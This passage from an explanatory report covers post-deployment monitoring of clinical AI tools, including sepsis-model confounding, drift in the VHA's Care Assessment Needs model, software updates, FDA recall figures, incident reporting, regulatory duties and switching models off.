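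*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (2022) discusses how treatment complicates monitoring, using the example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care alone. Treatment can make a sound model seem to be failing, or delay the discovery that a model really is failing. It can also corrupt retraining, because a new version trained on records of patients whose treatment prevented septic shock may underestimate the risk to similar patients and stop warning about them.

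The paper proposes looking only at patients who received standard care, and checking performance among patients with similar characteristics instead of in the whole group. For example, of the patients with a predicted risk of 40% who got no extra treatment, about 40% should develop shock. This depends on assumptions about how clinicians choose whom to treat. It would work if they relied only on information in the record, but doctors also notice when a patient looks grey and sweaty. The silent trial avoids the problem because its warnings cannot affect treatment, so its results are worth keeping as a baseline.

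### Drift in a national model

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model called Care Assessment Needs to estimate which patients will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated its scores for 7.2 million veterans and compared them with actual admissions and deaths from 2017 to 2021. The table shows the result of flagging the tenth of veterans with the highest scores.

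| | 2016 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted or died within 90 days | 3.76% | 2.97% |
| Correctly flagged | 1.82% | 1.42% |
| Wrongly flagged | 8.17% | 8.57% |
| Correctly not flagged | 88.05% | 88.45% |
| Accuracy (all correct results) | 89.87% | 89.87% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 18% | 14% |

Accuracy did not change, but the share of flags that were correct fell by four percentage points, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would have missed the decline. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the higher false positive rate produced 18,288 additional false positives.

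Most of the decline occurred because the score ranks patients, so about 10% of veterans are flagged however many fall ill. When fewer were admitted or died, more of the flags were false. The model still ranked patients about as well as before and flagged about 48% of those who were admitted or died. However, its predicted probabilities no longer matched outcomes in the highest-risk groups, which matter most for decisions.

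Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibrating a model for small, frequent shifts and retraining it for large, lasting ones. Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities, usually without changing the order of the patients. It would therefore leave the same tenth of veterans flagged, so the health service would have to flag fewer people or retrain the model. The researchers also tried removing the inputs that had changed and retraining the model on the 2016 data, but it drifted just as much.

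Drift can also distort figures that managers rely on. The share of flagged veterans who received a palliative care visit barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. Over the same period, the share of those visited who were false positives rose from 61% to 69%. Many of these patients may still have benefited, but the visit rate no longer described the same mix of patients.

There was no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. Most of the drift came with the pandemic, which changed who went to hospital and how often. Annual checks might have been enough from 2016 to 2018 but far too infrequent in 2020.

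### Updates and version records

Installing an update can also change a model's behaviour suddenly. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis by Li and colleagues (2026) of FDA-approved radiology devices with AI. It found that 44.9% had undergone software updates, and it linked injuries and recalls to software defects. Many updates fix faults, so that percentage is not a failure rate.

The Royal College of Radiologists describes two updates that went wrong. In one, a breast screening site upgraded its mammography system's software without changing the AI tool. The tool's recall rate tripled, and it flagged nearly half of all examinations until staff set a new threshold. In the other, a clinic updated a tool that measures lung nodules. An audit ran both versions on the same scans and found that they detected different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured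 sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. Running the new version silently alongside the old one before switching would have revealed these differences.

Staff can investigate such changes only if they know which version was running. In the UK, radiation regulations require an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. It must list the company, the product, the current version, the year the hospital first installed the software and the year it installed the current version. A year is not precise enough to identify the version running on a given day, so the system should store its version number with every recommendation. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends recording inputs, outputs, errors and the system's state with synchronised timestamps, so that researchers can reconstruct what happened.

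Rollback means returning to the previous version. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends a rollback plan for every update and a named person who approves it. Rollback is quick, but it does not always work. Reinstalling an old version of the breast screening tool would have achieved nothing, because the images had changed. An old version may also contain the fault the update was meant to fix.

### Incident reports and recalls

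Counts of incidents say little about how dangerous a device is without a count of how often people used it. Suppose one dosing system has 10 reported injuries and another has 2. If staff used the first a million times and the second 10,000 times, the reported rates are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 5,000, so the system with fewer reports has a rate 20 times as high. Reporting itself also varies:

reported injuries = uses × injuries per use × share of injuries reported

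Public databases usually give only the number of reported problems, without how often the device was used. If that number doubles, the device may have become more dangerous or more widely used, or staff may have become better at reporting. The same applies to the 266 FDA reports. A hospital can better interpret its own reports because it can use its logs to count every recommendation the device made.

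Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that each report include the product and version, the setting, the state of the input, the output and its uncertainty, the user's response, what happened next, the severity, the affected patient group and, where possible, the number of uses. For the patient whose weight somebody entered in pounds, such a report would connect the wrong entry to the order the doctor approved. A report that listed only "incorrect infusion rate" might lead the hospital to retrain the nurse. Reports of near misses should be just as detailed, because near misses follow the same path as injuries and are probably more common.

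Recalls are another warning sign. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 (4.8%) of 903 devices authorised by the FDA by August 2024 had been recalled. A recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, or removal from the market. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analysed the same devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* and found that half of the recalls came within 458 days of authorisation.

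| Type of device | Recalled |
|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 13 of 505 (2.6%) |
| Without one | 17 of 218 (7.8%) |
| No information about a study | 13 of 180 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 14 of 664 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 29 of 239 (12.1%) |

The differences are suggestive, but 43 recalls are too few to separate the causes. After adjustment for other characteristics, devices with no information about a study had an estimated 1.39 times the hazard of recall (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52). Problems with use were the most common kind, affecting 12 of the recalled devices. Software-only products may have few recalls because they are safer, or because a wrong number on a screen is harder to notice than a mechanical fault.

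Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) studied a slightly later list of devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Healthcare Dive reports that they found 60 recalled devices among 950, and that about 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. Frequent reviews are therefore useful in the first year. These recall figures do not measure harm, because a recall happens only after somebody notices a fault, and there has been less time to find faults in newer devices.

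### What the rules require after launch

Most legal duties after launch fall on manufacturers. In Great Britain, they must run a surveillance system throughout a device's life, in proportion to its risk. The Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to ask for the surveillance plan and to report incidents to the medicines and devices regulator rather than leave this to the supplier. The DCB0160 standard also requires hospitals in England to manage the risks of using the software.

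In the European Union, the medical device regulation makes manufacturers responsible for surveillance and requires them to issue safety notices about corrective action. The AI Act's further duties for medical devices are due to start in August 2028. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* cites a survey by the European Society of Radiology in which only 29% of those using AI devices considered themselves familiar with the existing rules.

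In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Individual clinicians may report voluntarily. These duties begin only when somebody suspects a problem with the device, so active monitoring is still needed. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch.

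The FDA can also authorise a manufacturer's updates in advance, under a predetermined change control plan. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* warns that updates outside the plan, or retraining by the hospital, may require new validation and change who is liable. A hospital that retrains a vasopressor model on its own patients' data may therefore take on some of the developer's responsibility. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* points out that existing frameworks also don't make clear who must respond when, for example, a clinician objects that an approved system no longer fits practice.

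### Switching off

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting both warning and stop thresholds in advance. For the vasopressor model, a doubling of abstentions could be a warning that triggers an investigation. If a wrong dose reaches a pump and the cause could recur that night, the consultant on duty should switch the model off at once, and needs the authority to do so without waiting for a committee. The model can stay off until the safety team has found the cause and tested the correction.

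Staff need a fallback for when the model is suspended or breaks down. The fallback is simple for vasopressors, because doctors and nurses can adjust the dose to the blood pressure as they did before. The screen must remove the last recommendation and state that the model is off, or somebody may follow a dose recommended hours earlier. Stopping is harder where the software has replaced staff. A breast screening programme that has cut its reading workload by 44% cannot return to double reading at short notice unless it still has enough radiologists.

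People may also rely on software that isn't working for their patient. In a hypothetical case from the Royal College of Radiologists, an emergency department uses software to move urgent head scans up the radiologist's list. The software is not approved for children, so it does not prioritise the scan of a child with a brain haemorrhage. The radiographer sees the abnormality but assumes the software will flag it, and the report comes hours late. Afterwards, the department keeps the software for adults and moves every child's head scan to the top of the list.

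Eventually a hospital will withdraw the model for good, perhaps because a better one exists or the developer has stopped supporting it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations retire models. Doctors who have used a model for years may need to practise working without it, and other software may depend on its output. The hospital should keep the logs, because a claim or an inquiry may come years later, and without them nobody could work out why the screen had shown a particular number.
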